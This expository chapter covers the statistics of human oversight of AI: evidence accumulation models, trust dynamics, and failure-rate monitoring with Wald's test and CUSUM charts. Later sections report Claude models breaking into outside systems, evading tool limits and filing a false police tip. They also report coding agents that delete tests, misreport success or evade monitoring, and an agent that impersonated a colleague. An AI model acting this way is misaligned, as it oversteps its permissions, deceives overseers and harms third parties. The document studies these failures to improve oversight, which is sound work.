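Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other rule with the same error rates as Wald's test needs fewer observations on average. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) explains that a different rule is best when the amount of evidence is fixed, as it might be if a reviewer's screen moved on after one minute. The reviewer should then use the whole minute and compare the total evidence with a single limit. This gives clear cases more time than they need and doubtful cases too little. Organisations can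 also apply Wald's test to a system's failure rate over many outputs, as the next section describes.

The rule assumes that the overseer can keep a running total. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, tested people on a task that makes this difficult. Participants steered a ship on a screen with six other ships, one of which was either hunting or shadowing them. They gathered evidence by moving and watching how the other ships responded, until they felt ready to name the hostile ship and its behaviour. Every ship departed from its usual pattern on about a quarter of its moves, so no single move was conclusive.

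In earlier versions of the task, unaided participants were right about half the time, compared with 8% for guessing. An imperfect aid that highlighted the most suspicious ship made people faster and more accurate, but their detection was still suboptimal. Patton and colleagues stress that the task puts a heavy load on working memory because participants have to remember how every ship moved over several turns. An overseer may likewise see each relevant cue but lose track of what the cues indicate together.

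### The drift diffusion model

Psychologists use a continuous version of Wald's test, the drift diffusion model, to describe how people make quick choices between two options. A tally of evidence, X, starts at zero and moves until it reaches a boundary at +b, where the overseer flags the output, or at −b, where the overseer passes it. Over each short stretch of time, the tally changes by:

dX = v dt + s dW

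The drift, v, is the average rate at which evidence accumulates, and s is the size of the random fluctuations, dW, around it. The tally drifts up at rate v when the output is faulty and down at the same rate when it is sound. The fluctuations sometimes carry the tally to the wrong boundary.

The chance of an error follows from the odds. When the tally is at x, the evidence so far is e^(2vx/s²) times as probable for a faulty output as for a sound one. If the two kinds of output are equally common, an overseer who stops at +b is therefore right with odds of e^(2vb/s²) to 1. By symmetry, the same is true at −b, so:

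error probability = 1 / (1 + e^(2vb/s²))

The mean decision time follows from the average position at which the tally stops. For a faulty output, the tally ends at +b when the overseer is right and at −b when the overseer is wrong, which averages out to b × (1 − 2 × error probability), or b × tanh(vb/s²). Since the noise averages to zero, this distance must also equal the drift multiplied by the mean time. Dividing by v gives:

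mean decision time = (b/v) × tanh(vb/s²)

Raising b trades speed for accuracy, because a longer wait lets the random fluctuations average out. With v and s both at 1, raising b from 1 to 2 cuts errors from 12% to 2% and lengthens the mean decision time from 0.76 to 1.93 units. Raising b to 3 adds about another unit of time but removes fewer errors, cutting the rate from 2% to 0.2%.

The formula covers only the time spent weighing evidence. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), a paper on fitting the model to data, explains that a person's measured response time also includes non-decision time. For a reviewer, that would be the time it takes to read the screen and click a button. Researchers fit the model to both the choices and the response times, which lets them estimate drift and boundaries separately. Bogacz and colleagues note that the model also reproduces a regular pattern in human response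 times, where most are fairly short but a long tail is slow.

### Poor cues, haste and trust

In the model, an overseer may make more mistakes because of weak evidence, haste or a strong prior expectation. Weak evidence lowers the drift, haste brings the boundaries closer together, and prior trust in the system moves the starting point towards "pass". *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments broadly support these links, although a change in a task rarely affects one parameter alone.

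If the starting point is off-centre, the error formula has to allow for unequal distances to the boundaries. *Computational Characterization of Decision Making During Trans-saccadic Visual Perception*, a study of visual judgements, uses such a formula. With s = 1, and with A and B as the distances to the flag and pass boundaries, it is:

probability of a flag = (e^(2vB) − 1) / (e^(2vB) − e^(−2vA))

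Here v is positive for faulty outputs and negative for sound ones. The table applies the formulas to an overseer with a drift of 1, boundaries at ±1 and a starting point of zero, and then changes one parameter at a time.

| | Faults missed | Sound outputs flagged | Mean time, faulty outputs | Mean time, sound outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12% | 12% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Poor cues (drift 0.5) | 27% | 27% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
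| Haste (boundaries ±0.5) | 27% | 27% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Prior trust (start −0.5) | 36% | 3% | 0.79 | 0.44 |

Poor cues and haste produce the same error rates here, but the hasty overseer decides four times as fast. A manager who sees only the errors can't tell which problem to fix. The hasty overseer would make fewer errors with a little more time per case. The overseer with poor cues could also get back to 12% errors by moving the boundaries out to ±2, but each judgement would then take 3.05 units, four times the baseline. Better cues would reduce errors without adding so much time, if the organisation can provide them.

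Speed alone is no better as a guide to ability. Hedge, Powell and colleagues (2018), in *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs*, pooled 114 comparisons between easier and harder versions of common laboratory tasks. How much people slowed down on the harder version was only weakly related to how many extra errors they made, with an average correlation of 0.17. According to accumulation models, this may be because people differ both in how fast they take in evidence, which pushes the correlation up, and in how much evidence they require (their caution), which pushes it down. An organisation that ranks its reviewers by speed or by error count may therefore be ranking them by caution rather than ability.

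Prior trust can be justified. Starting at −0.5 is correct if about 27% of outputs are faulty, because it matches the prior odds. At that base rate, the trusting and neutral overseers both err in 12% of cases, but the trusting one takes 0.53 units per judgement instead of 0.76. Most of the trusting overseer's errors are misses, however, which matters if misses do more harm than false alarms. If the system gets worse until half its outputs are faulty, an overseer who keeps the old starting point errs in 19% of cases.

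Trust may also affect how an overseer reads the evidence. *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training*, a study of how partners influence each other's visual judgements, distinguishes a bias in the starting point from a bias in the drift. A biased starting point gives one answer a head start, which matters less as the overseer demands more evidence, whereas a biased drift distorts every piece of evidence. If the drift bias is strong enough to make a faulty output drift towards "pass", the overseer becomes more likely to approve that output the longer they look.

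### What advice does to the tally

When a system recommends an answer, the recommendation could give that answer a head start, make evidence for it build up faster, or make evidence against it build up more slowly. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues tested these possibilities in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (2021), using a simulated air traffic control task. The 24 participants were students and members of the public, not controllers. On each trial, they had eight seconds to decide whether two aircraft on crossing paths would come too close. Each participant made 2,400 decisions, half of them alone and half with an aid that was right 90% of the time.

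Participants were 89% accurate on matched trials without the aid. Correct advice raised their accuracy to 94%, and wrong advice lowered it to 73%. Since the aid was wrong on one trial in ten, accuracy with the aid was about 92% overall, slightly better than the participants alone (89%) or the aid alone (90%). The participants who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice.

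Participants overruled 73% of the wrong recommendations and 6% of the right ones, which in signal detection terms gives a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about 0.5. If they had ignored the aid and performed as they did alone, they would have overruled 89% of its wrong recommendations and 11% of its right ones, for a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of 0. The advice therefore made them more reluctant to disagree and perhaps slightly less able to tell good advice from bad. The response times offer some evidence of how it had this effect.

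Strickland and colleagues used a model in which each answer has its own tally of evidence, called an accumulator. The two accumulators race, and the first to reach its threshold determines the answer. Unlike in the diffusion model, evidence for one answer is not automatically evidence against the other, so advice can speed up one accumulator ("excitation") or slow down the other ("inhibition").

Strickland and colleagues found that the advice mostly inhibited the answer it did not recommend. Advice that the aircraft were in conflict slowed the build-up of evidence that they were not, and vice versa. This slowing was 10 to 13 standard deviations from zero, relative to the uncertainty in each estimate, while the boost to the recommended answer was only 2 to 3. The advice barely changed the thresholds. They also tested a version in which the advice gave the recommended answer a head start, but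 the data did not support it.

Inhibition holds back the rival answer, but the person still has to take in enough information about the aircraft to reach a threshold before answering. Participants were therefore not simply copying the aid. When the aid was wrong, evidence for the right answer built up more slowly, so correct answers took 2.48 seconds on average, compared with 2.02 seconds on matched trials without the aid. When the aid was right, it made little difference to speed. A tight deadline would therefore be most likely to cut off the judgements in which a person was about to catch the system's mistake.

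Participants in the experiment had good reasons to think for themselves. The instructions warned them that the aid was imperfect, wrongly accepting its advice was penalised nine times as heavily as wrongly rejecting it, and they received feedback after every error. Few overseers work under such conditions. The aid was also about as accurate as the participants. *Automated decision aids* (2023), which used a similar task, compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. People mainly treated the less reliable aid's recommendation as advice, but they accumulated evidence directly from the more reliable aid's recommendation. Those who did this more also reported more trust in the aid.

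That direct route is riskier for oversight, because a strong enough recommendation could trigger an approval without any evidence from the case. It also does not fit well with *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026), which proposes that smooth, effortless AI output shifts the user's starting point and that deliberate obstacles in the interface would move it back. The paper offers no data for this proposal, and in the air traffic task at least, advice affected how evidence built up rather than the starting point.

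The evidence for inhibition is somewhat uneven. In their 2026 guide, Strickland and colleagues reanalysed a later experiment in which participants also had to watch for particular aircraft call signs in some blocks. They measured the support for inhibition with a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio for comparing hypotheses. It was about 547 in the blocks with the extra task. In the blocks without it, the Bayes factor was 1.0, which favours neither hypothesis, although another test in the same analysis did point to inhibition there. The data gave no clear support for excitation in either kind of block.

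### Choosing an informant is a different task

Researchers have also fitted the diffusion model to decisions about whether to consult an AI system. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, gave 102 Colombian university students 30 hypothetical situations in which they might need guidance, some calling for factual information and others concerning relationships with people. For each, the students moved a slider between an AI system, such as ChatGPT, and a human adviser.

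The average drift was −1.26 for factual situations and 0.70 for social ones, with negative values favouring the AI system. The starting point was 0.52, where 0.5 is neutral, and the boundaries differed only modestly. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas conclude that the students' preferences came from how they processed each situation rather than from a general leaning towards people or machines. They suggest that the fast drift towards AI on factual questions reflects reduced vigilance.

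However, the students never saw an answer from either adviser, so they had nothing to be vigilant about. An overseer examines an output that is either faulty or sound, and drift measures how well the evidence separates the two. A choice between informants has no correct answer in this sense, so there are no hits or false alarms to count. Drift then measures how strongly a situation makes someone prefer one source. Someone who always turns to a chatbot for facts may still be very good at spotting its mistakes.

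The AI option was always on the left in this study, which makes the neutral starting point harder to interpret, though it can't explain why preferences reversed between factual and social situations. The study also reports a correlation of 0.74 between drift and the students' confidence, but a strong correlation was to be expected because the same slider position recorded both confidence and choice.

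## How evidence adds up over many outputs

A radiologist judges one report at a time, but the hospital also has to judge the tool that produces them. For this, the clinical safety officer needs a record of past outputs, each checked and marked as a failure or as clean. A long run of clean outputs is reassuring, but ruling out a rare failure takes thousands of them.

### What a clean record can prove

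Suppose a tool fails at a rate of p, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that n outputs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, the officer sets that chance at 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives the rule of three:

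p ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean outputs, the officer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean outputs. The approximation is a little too pessimistic for very short records, giving an upper limit of 30% after ten clean outputs when the exact limit is 26%.

The 95% describes the method. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, 3,000 outputs in a row would be clean at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which also depends on what the officer had reason to believe beforehand. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would arrive at nearly the same bound. An officer who knows that similar tools fail once in 200 outputs should remain more suspicious.

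One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and a second raises it to 6.3. One failure in 3,000 outputs therefore raises the bound to 1.6 in 1,000, and the officer needs about 4,700 outputs in total, with no second failure, to bring it back down to 1 in 1,000.

The rule also assumes that the reviewers catch every failure. If they catch only a share h of them, the bound rises to 3/(n × h). If reviewers with the 44% hit rate of the *EduPanel* experts found nothing wrong in 3,000 outputs, the failure rate could still be as high as 2.3 in 1,000.

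### Choosing between two failure rates

A hospital often has a more practical decision to make, such as whether to keep a tool or withdraw it. Wald's stopping rule, which the previous section applied to the citations in one report, works here too, with whole outputs as the evidence. Suppose the vendor promises a failure rate of 1%, the hospital would withdraw the tool at 5%, and it accepts a 5% risk of each wrong decision. The scores and limits are:

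each failure adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.609

each clean output adds ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.041

the limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05) = ±2.944

Two failures within the first eight outputs are enough for the hospital to decide for the higher rate. The two failures add 3.219 to the total and the six clean outputs subtract 0.247, which leaves the total just above the limit. With no failures, the hospital needs 72 clean outputs in a row to decide for the lower rate. Each failure cancels about 39 clean outputs, so with one failure the hospital needs 111.

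By Wald's approximation, the test takes 64 outputs on average if the true failure rate is 5% and 107 if it is 1%. The real averages are somewhat higher because the total usually overshoots the limit. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates would need about 180 outputs, with five failures as the cutoff.

The hospital can check the total after every output because the limits already allow for repeated checks. Ordinary significance tests do not allow for them, so someone who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate at five points in a growing record will get at least one false alarm about 14% of the time.

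By the rule of three, 72 clean outputs show only that the failure rate is below about 4%. This is evidence against 5%, but it does not establish 1%. The hospital decides on 1% only because it is choosing between those two rates. If the true rate is about 2.5%, failures and clean outputs balance each other on average, so the running total has no steady trend and the hospital is about equally likely to decide on either rate.

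### Detecting a change

Wald's test assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but a tool may work well for a year and then get worse because the hospital buys a new scanner or the vendor updates the model. If the running total simply continued, it would be slow to show the change. At a failure rate of 1%, the total falls by about 0.025 per output on average, so after 10,000 outputs it is near −247. If the rate then jumps to 5%, the total rises by about 0.041 per output on average and needs about 6,000 outputs to get back to zero.

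The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score of the latest output)

The chart uses the same scores as Wald's test. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit, h, but has no lower limit at which monitoring stops, because the hospital has to keep checking that the tool works. The total cannot fall below zero, so good performance in the past cannot hide a later decline.

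If the chart runs long enough, it will eventually raise a false alarm, so an error rate of 5% has no meaning here. The officer instead compares the average number of outputs between false alarms with the average delay in detecting a real change. For the 1% and 5% failure rates, these are:

| Alarm limit (h) | Outputs between false alarms, if the rate stays at 1% | Outputs until the alarm, if the rate jumps to 5% |
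|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 1,060 | 62 |
| 4 | 3,450 | 87 |
| 5 | 10,400 | 113 |

Raising the limit by one unit roughly triples the time between false alarms but adds only about 25 outputs to the delay in detecting a change. A hospital that runs 100 scans a day would have a false alarm every 11 days with the lowest limit and every 15 weeks with the highest. With the highest limit, it would detect the change half a day later than with the lowest.

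Small changes take much longer to detect. A chart with a limit of 4, designed to catch the CT tool's slip from missing 4% of bleeds to missing 6%, would take roughly 700 bleeds to raise the alarm, or about a year if the hospital sees two bleeds a day. It would raise a false alarm about every 14,000 bleeds.

A chart can be much better than memory for detecting large changes. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, few participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse. A chart set to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 50% one, with a limit of 2.94, would have raised an alarm by the 27th of the 40 recordings, whatever the order of the errors within each block of ten. But someone would have had to enter the correct diagnosis after each recording, and in a real clinic that diagnosis may take weeks to arrive.

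When correct answers come late, an organisation can watch for drift in the inputs or outputs instead. It might track the share of scans from each type of scanner, or the share in which the tool reports a bleed. These figures are available at once but ambiguous. A rise in reported bleeds could mean that the tool has become oversensitive or that the hospital has started taking more trauma patients. The tool can also get worse without changing either figure, for instance if missed bleeds and false reports increase by the same number.

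### Unfairness between groups

Checking whether a system treats groups unfairly is part of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. It requires looking at many of the system's decisions, because approval rates differ between groups by chance even when the system is fair.

Suppose a lender's system approves 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. If the true approval rate were 45% for both groups, the difference between two samples of this size would have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. A gap of 10 points or more would turn up by chance about 16% of the time, so 100 applicants per group are too few to draw a conclusion.

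The usual calculation fixes two risks. The overseer accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. On the bell curve, these correspond to 1.960 and 0.842 standard deviations. The number needed in each group is:

n = [1.960 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.842 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / 0.10² ≈ 388

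The first square root describes the scatter if the two groups share one approval rate, and the second describes it if their rates differ. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap to 5 points raises the number of applicants needed to about 1,565 per group. The overseer also needs more applicants when one group is much smaller than the other. If only a tenth of the applicants belong to the less favoured group, the total needed is about 2,160, compared with 776 when the groups are equal in size.

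A caseworker who handles ten applications a week would take about a year and a half to see 776 applications, and would have to remember the outcomes for each group. Even a perfectly fair-minded reviewer would face this limit, because it comes from the number of cases involved. The experiments on reviewers of biased systems concern what people do with the cases they see.

If fairness means equal treatment of qualified applicants, the overseer has to compare approval rates among those applicants only, because a statistically reliable gap among all applicants doesn't prove unfairness. Someone therefore has to establish which applicants qualify. If half of them do, the comparison needs twice as many applicants in total.

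An overseer who can run the system on test cases can gather evidence more quickly by submitting the same application twice, changing only the applicant's name or sex. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, one pair with different answers shows that the change affected the decision. A single pair doesn't show how often this happens, and the test won't expose a system that disadvantages a group through something else, such as postcode.

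### Failures that share a cause

The calculations above treat outputs as independent, like coin tosses, but the steps of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, are clearly not independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

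The sensible unit to count is the whole run, because the turns within a run aren't independent. In 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through. Someone who scored each turn separately would record dozens of failures that all followed from the same early mistakes. An agent that made no such mistake could produce an equally long string of clean turns, which wouldn't be independent successes either. The study can't supply a failure rate for these agents, since it included only failed runs and an AI model did the annotation.

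Ordinary outputs can also share causes, such as a misleading template that affects every report in a batch. If batches contain m outputs each and the outputs in a batch have a correlation of ρ, then n outputs are worth roughly this many independent ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If outputs come in batches of ten and the correlation between outputs in a batch is 0.5, 3,000 outputs without a fault provide about as much evidence as 545 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.55% on the fault rate, instead of 0.1%.

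### Changes in the model or its work

A record of outputs is evidence about the version of the system that produced them. After an update, 3,000 clean outputs from the old version may be a reason for optimism about the new one, but they don't set an upper limit on its failure rate.

The failure rate can also change because the mix of cases changes, even if the system stays the same. Suppose a hospital's tool fails on 0.1% of routine scans and 2% of difficult ones. If 10% of the scans are difficult, the overall failure rate is 0.29%. If the hospital becomes a trauma centre and the difficult share rises to 30%, the overall rate rises to 0.67%. A CUSUM chart might well raise an alarm, and it would be correct that the overall rate had risen, but retraining the tool would be the wrong response because the tool has not degraded. Separate charts for routine and difficult scans would show that neither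 rate had changed, though each chart would have fewer cases and so take longer to detect a real decline.

### Selective review

Reviewers usually examine the outputs that look most suspicious. This finds more faults per hour, but it gives a poor estimate of how many there are. Suppose a filter flags 100 of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers find 20 faults among them. They then check a random 100 of the other 9,900 and find none. By the rule of three, up to 3% of those 9,900 outputs, or about 300, could still be faulty, so the 20 known faults may be most of the total or a small part of it.

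*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a search with this problem. During tests of their hacking ability, Claude models were told they were in a closed simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. They gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

Anthropic searched for transcripts, the logs of what a model did, in which Claude might have had internet access during such a test. It scanned about 141,000 of them and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. But the AI agent that did the search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while preparing material for the evaluation organisation METR, and found a fourth incident from January, evidence of which had been in its logs for about seven months.

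The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Random sampling could not have replaced the filter. A random sample would have to contain more than half of the 481 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including even one of the four incidents. Reading the 9.2 million transcripts alone would take one person more than 75 working years at a minute each.

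The search could find only incidents that left the signs it was filtering for. Finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence that the filter works, because a search that caught just 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. All four also occurred in tests from the same outside partner with the same misconfiguration, so the risk may be far higher where that fault exists than the average suggests. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the rule of three and conclude that serious incidents happen in fewer than one in 100 million transcripts.

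### Unknown true answers

Someone has to decide whether each output was a failure, but often nobody knows. If the CT tool reports no bleeding and the radiologist agrees, the patient may never have another scan, so a missed bleed can be recorded as a correct output. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

With AI agents, the evidence may be somewhere the user doesn't look. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with programming agents, some from a public collection and some from her own organisation, the AI oversight lab Transluce. In one session, an agent announced that it had converted a set of software tests, although it had deleted one it failed to convert. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but a user who read only the cheerful final summary would have thought the work was sound.

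Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of sessions, and severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% as well. With so many sessions, chance alone makes each figure uncertain by only about 0.3 percentage points. Errors in classifying the sessions could matter more. If reviewers catch a share of the real failures (their hit rate) and wrongly flag a share of the sound outputs (their false-alarm rate), the true failure rate is:

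true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a review flags 2% of sessions, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The true failure rate is then about 1.3%. If the false-alarm rate were 2%, the same result would be compatible with no failures. Collecting more sessions would not resolve this uncertainty. The organisation would need to have some sessions checked more thoroughly to measure both rates.

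### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes further actions that Claude took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Claude models also submitted sensitive forms, and one of these cases has the clearest public timeline.

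Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, and submitted the form. Anthropic thinks the model was just producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone.

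ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the police department dated the tip to 18 July at 11:27 p.m. Anthropic told the police that it had discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after the tip. The police say they heard about it nine days later, on 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

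However, there was evidence from the first day, because the tip was in the police website's records. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found it there after Anthropic told them about it. The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it didn't reach detectives, and no one at the department had a reason to ask where it came from.

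The tip also contained signs that something was wrong. It referred to a description of the perpetrator, but there was none on the page. The model had written a request for the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty. A person who compared the tip with the page could probably have seen within a minute that it was worthless. To recognise it as the work of an AI system, they would have needed Anthropic's records of the test.

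Even a reviewer who read those records might have found no clear violation of Claude's instructions. Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The large search that Anthropic described in September might not have found the tip either, because its result concerned incidents at least as severe as the break-ins, and Anthropic considers this one much milder.

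Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked all the disclosed cases in tests. This result is only weak evidence that the tools will block future cases, because the company already knew what they had to catch.

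## How experience changes trust and checking

Most overseers don't keep a good enough record of checked outputs to calculate how often a tool fails. Instead, they see one output after another and form an impression of how far they can rely on the system, which researchers call trust. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024), 65 people directed a simulated robot arm and could move a slider at any time to rate their trust in it. They said they had based their ratings mainly on how well the robot performed.

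Trust matters to oversight because people tend to check less when they trust more, but checking doesn't depend only on trust. A radiologist who trusts the CT tool may still check every report because the hospital requires it. At the end of a long shift, a radiologist may also approve reports without checking them, despite distrusting the tool.

### A model of trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a person's trust with two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. A success adds a fixed amount, the success weight, to α. A failure adds the failure weight to β. The predicted level of trust is the good share of the total:

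trust = α / (α + β)

In the full model, trust follows a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose mean is this value and which narrows as the totals grow. If both weights are 1, the model is Bayes' rule for estimating a success rate. In that case, someone who starts with an α of 6 and a β of 4 reasons as if they had already seen six successes and four failures.

Suppose an overseer starts from those totals but has a success weight of 2 and a failure weight of 5, the same ratio as in one of Guo and Yang's illustrations. Ten successes, one failure and a further run of successes give:

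| Experience so far | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 1 success | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 successes | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 10 successes | 26 | 4 | 0.87 |
| Then 1 failure | 26 | 9 | 0.74 |
| Then 17 more successes | 60 | 9 | 0.87 |

The failure lowers trust to about its level after the third success, and the overseer needs 17 more successes to regain the lost trust. If successes and failures both had a weight of 2, trust would have fallen only to 0.81 and recovered after seven successes.

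The same failure matters less as experience grows. On the very first output it would have cut trust by 0.20, but after 100 successes it would cut it by only 0.02. Trust therefore settles down, and if the system is right in a constant share r of cases, it approaches:

long-run trust = (r × success weight) / [r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight]

For a system that is right 90% of the time, this overseer's trust settles at 0.78, while equal weights would bring it to 0.90. Settling makes sense as long as the system doesn't change, as Guo and Yang assume. If the system gets worse after a long good run, the overseer reacts slowly because the earlier successes offset the new failures, as they would in a running total without the CUSUM chart's floor at zero.

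Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' images, with help from an imperfect detector. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model predicted a person's ratings from the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models.

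For most participants, the model gave failures more weight than successes. It did not fit everyone. Some people's trust swung up and down throughout, and four people almost always reported very little trust, however the drones performed.

### How people respond to failures

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured how trust changes from one output to the next. Their 75 participants studied a series of pictures and then tried to recognise them in 40 pairs. For each pair they made a choice, received a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again, and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Trust rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average after a correct recommendation and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after a wrong one.

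Much of this difference would appear even in someone who weighed successes and failures equally. If their trust were at 0.75, it would fall three times as far after a failure as it would rise after a success, because the failure is further from what they expected. The ratio in the experiment was roughly the same.

The final ratings are better evidence that failures affect trust more than successes do. Average trust ended at 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, respectively. In Guo and Yang's model, trust would settle at those levels if each failure counted 1.4 to 2 times as much as a success. This assumes that participants who gave a trust rating of 74 meant they expected the aid to be right 74% of the time, which they may not have.

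Trust also depended on whether participants ended the trial with the right answer. When they had first chosen correctly and the aid then gave wrong advice, trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the wrong answer but only 3.7 if they kept the right one, even though the aid had made the same mistake. Overseers may likewise lower their trust too little after catching a fault, although a fault they catch is as good evidence about the system as one they miss.

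People's stated views of an AI often don't change at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar questions, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI was right about 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on the three tasks (*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 2026, the team's original paper). After each of ten trials per task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported how likely they thought it was to be right in future.

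In 67% of trials, participants left their report of the AI's accuracy unchanged. On average, reports moved about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, but the reports that did change moved almost the full distance. Biswas and colleagues point out that participants who left a report unchanged may have changed their minds slightly without bothering to enter it. Still, participants who never changed a report ended each task about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 points for the others.

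Among the participants whose reports did change, the rule that most often fitted best was one in which recent events dominate:

new belief = old belief + learning rate × (latest outcome − old belief)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the learning rate can differ between the two. This rule was the best fit for 26% of the series of reports, second only to no change, at 36%. These shares are rough because the series were short. In simulations where this rule was the true one, the analysis identified it only 40% of the time.

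Suppose someone has a learning rate of 0.1 for successes and 0.25 for failures. A failure removes a quarter of this person's trust, whether it follows ten successes or a thousand, so they react quickly if the system gets worse. But each success then closes a tenth of the remaining gap to full trust, and after 30 successes only about 4% of the drop is left. If the system fails once in 100 outputs, this person will be close to full trust most of the time, because the effect of each failure has almost disappeared by the time the next one happens.

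### Which mistakes people forgive

People react more strongly to some failures than to others, which neither of these rules accounts for. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a paper on robot failures, reviews evidence that trust falls most sharply after the first failure, and that people may adapt more easily to repeated failures of one kind than to unpredictable ones. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) cites a study of autonomous vehicles in which problems inside the system, such as a broken sensor, affected trust more than outside problems such as roadworks. This is reasonable, since a broken sensor is likely to cause trouble again elsewhere.

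Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, studied how people judge different kinds of misses. In each of three experiments, 33 members of the public looked at 48 sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks. Next to each image was a copy on which Müller had highlighted by hand, in red, the people an AI had supposedly detected. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100.

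In the first experiment, the average rating was 95.0 when the AI detected everyone, 66.2 when it missed someone who was relatively hard to see (for example, far away, partly hidden or in an unusual posture), and 53.9 when it missed someone in plain sight. Participants therefore took off about 29 points for a plausible miss and about 12 more for an implausible one.

The missed person's position made an even bigger difference. Participants gave plausible misses an average rating of 36 when the person was on the tracks close to the train, and 82 when the person was far away and clear of the tracks. Müller had told them that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger, so their ratings were a distorted measure of how well it detects people. But an overseer who wants to prevent harm has good reason to care more about missing a person in front of the train.

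Participants gave less attention to how often the AI failed. The average rating was 69 when it missed someone in two of the ten images and 56 when it did so in three, but stayed about the same from three to ten. They also gave no extra credit for difficult successes, so detecting fifteen people earned no more than detecting one. Many started from full marks and took points off for mistakes rather than tallying successes and failures.

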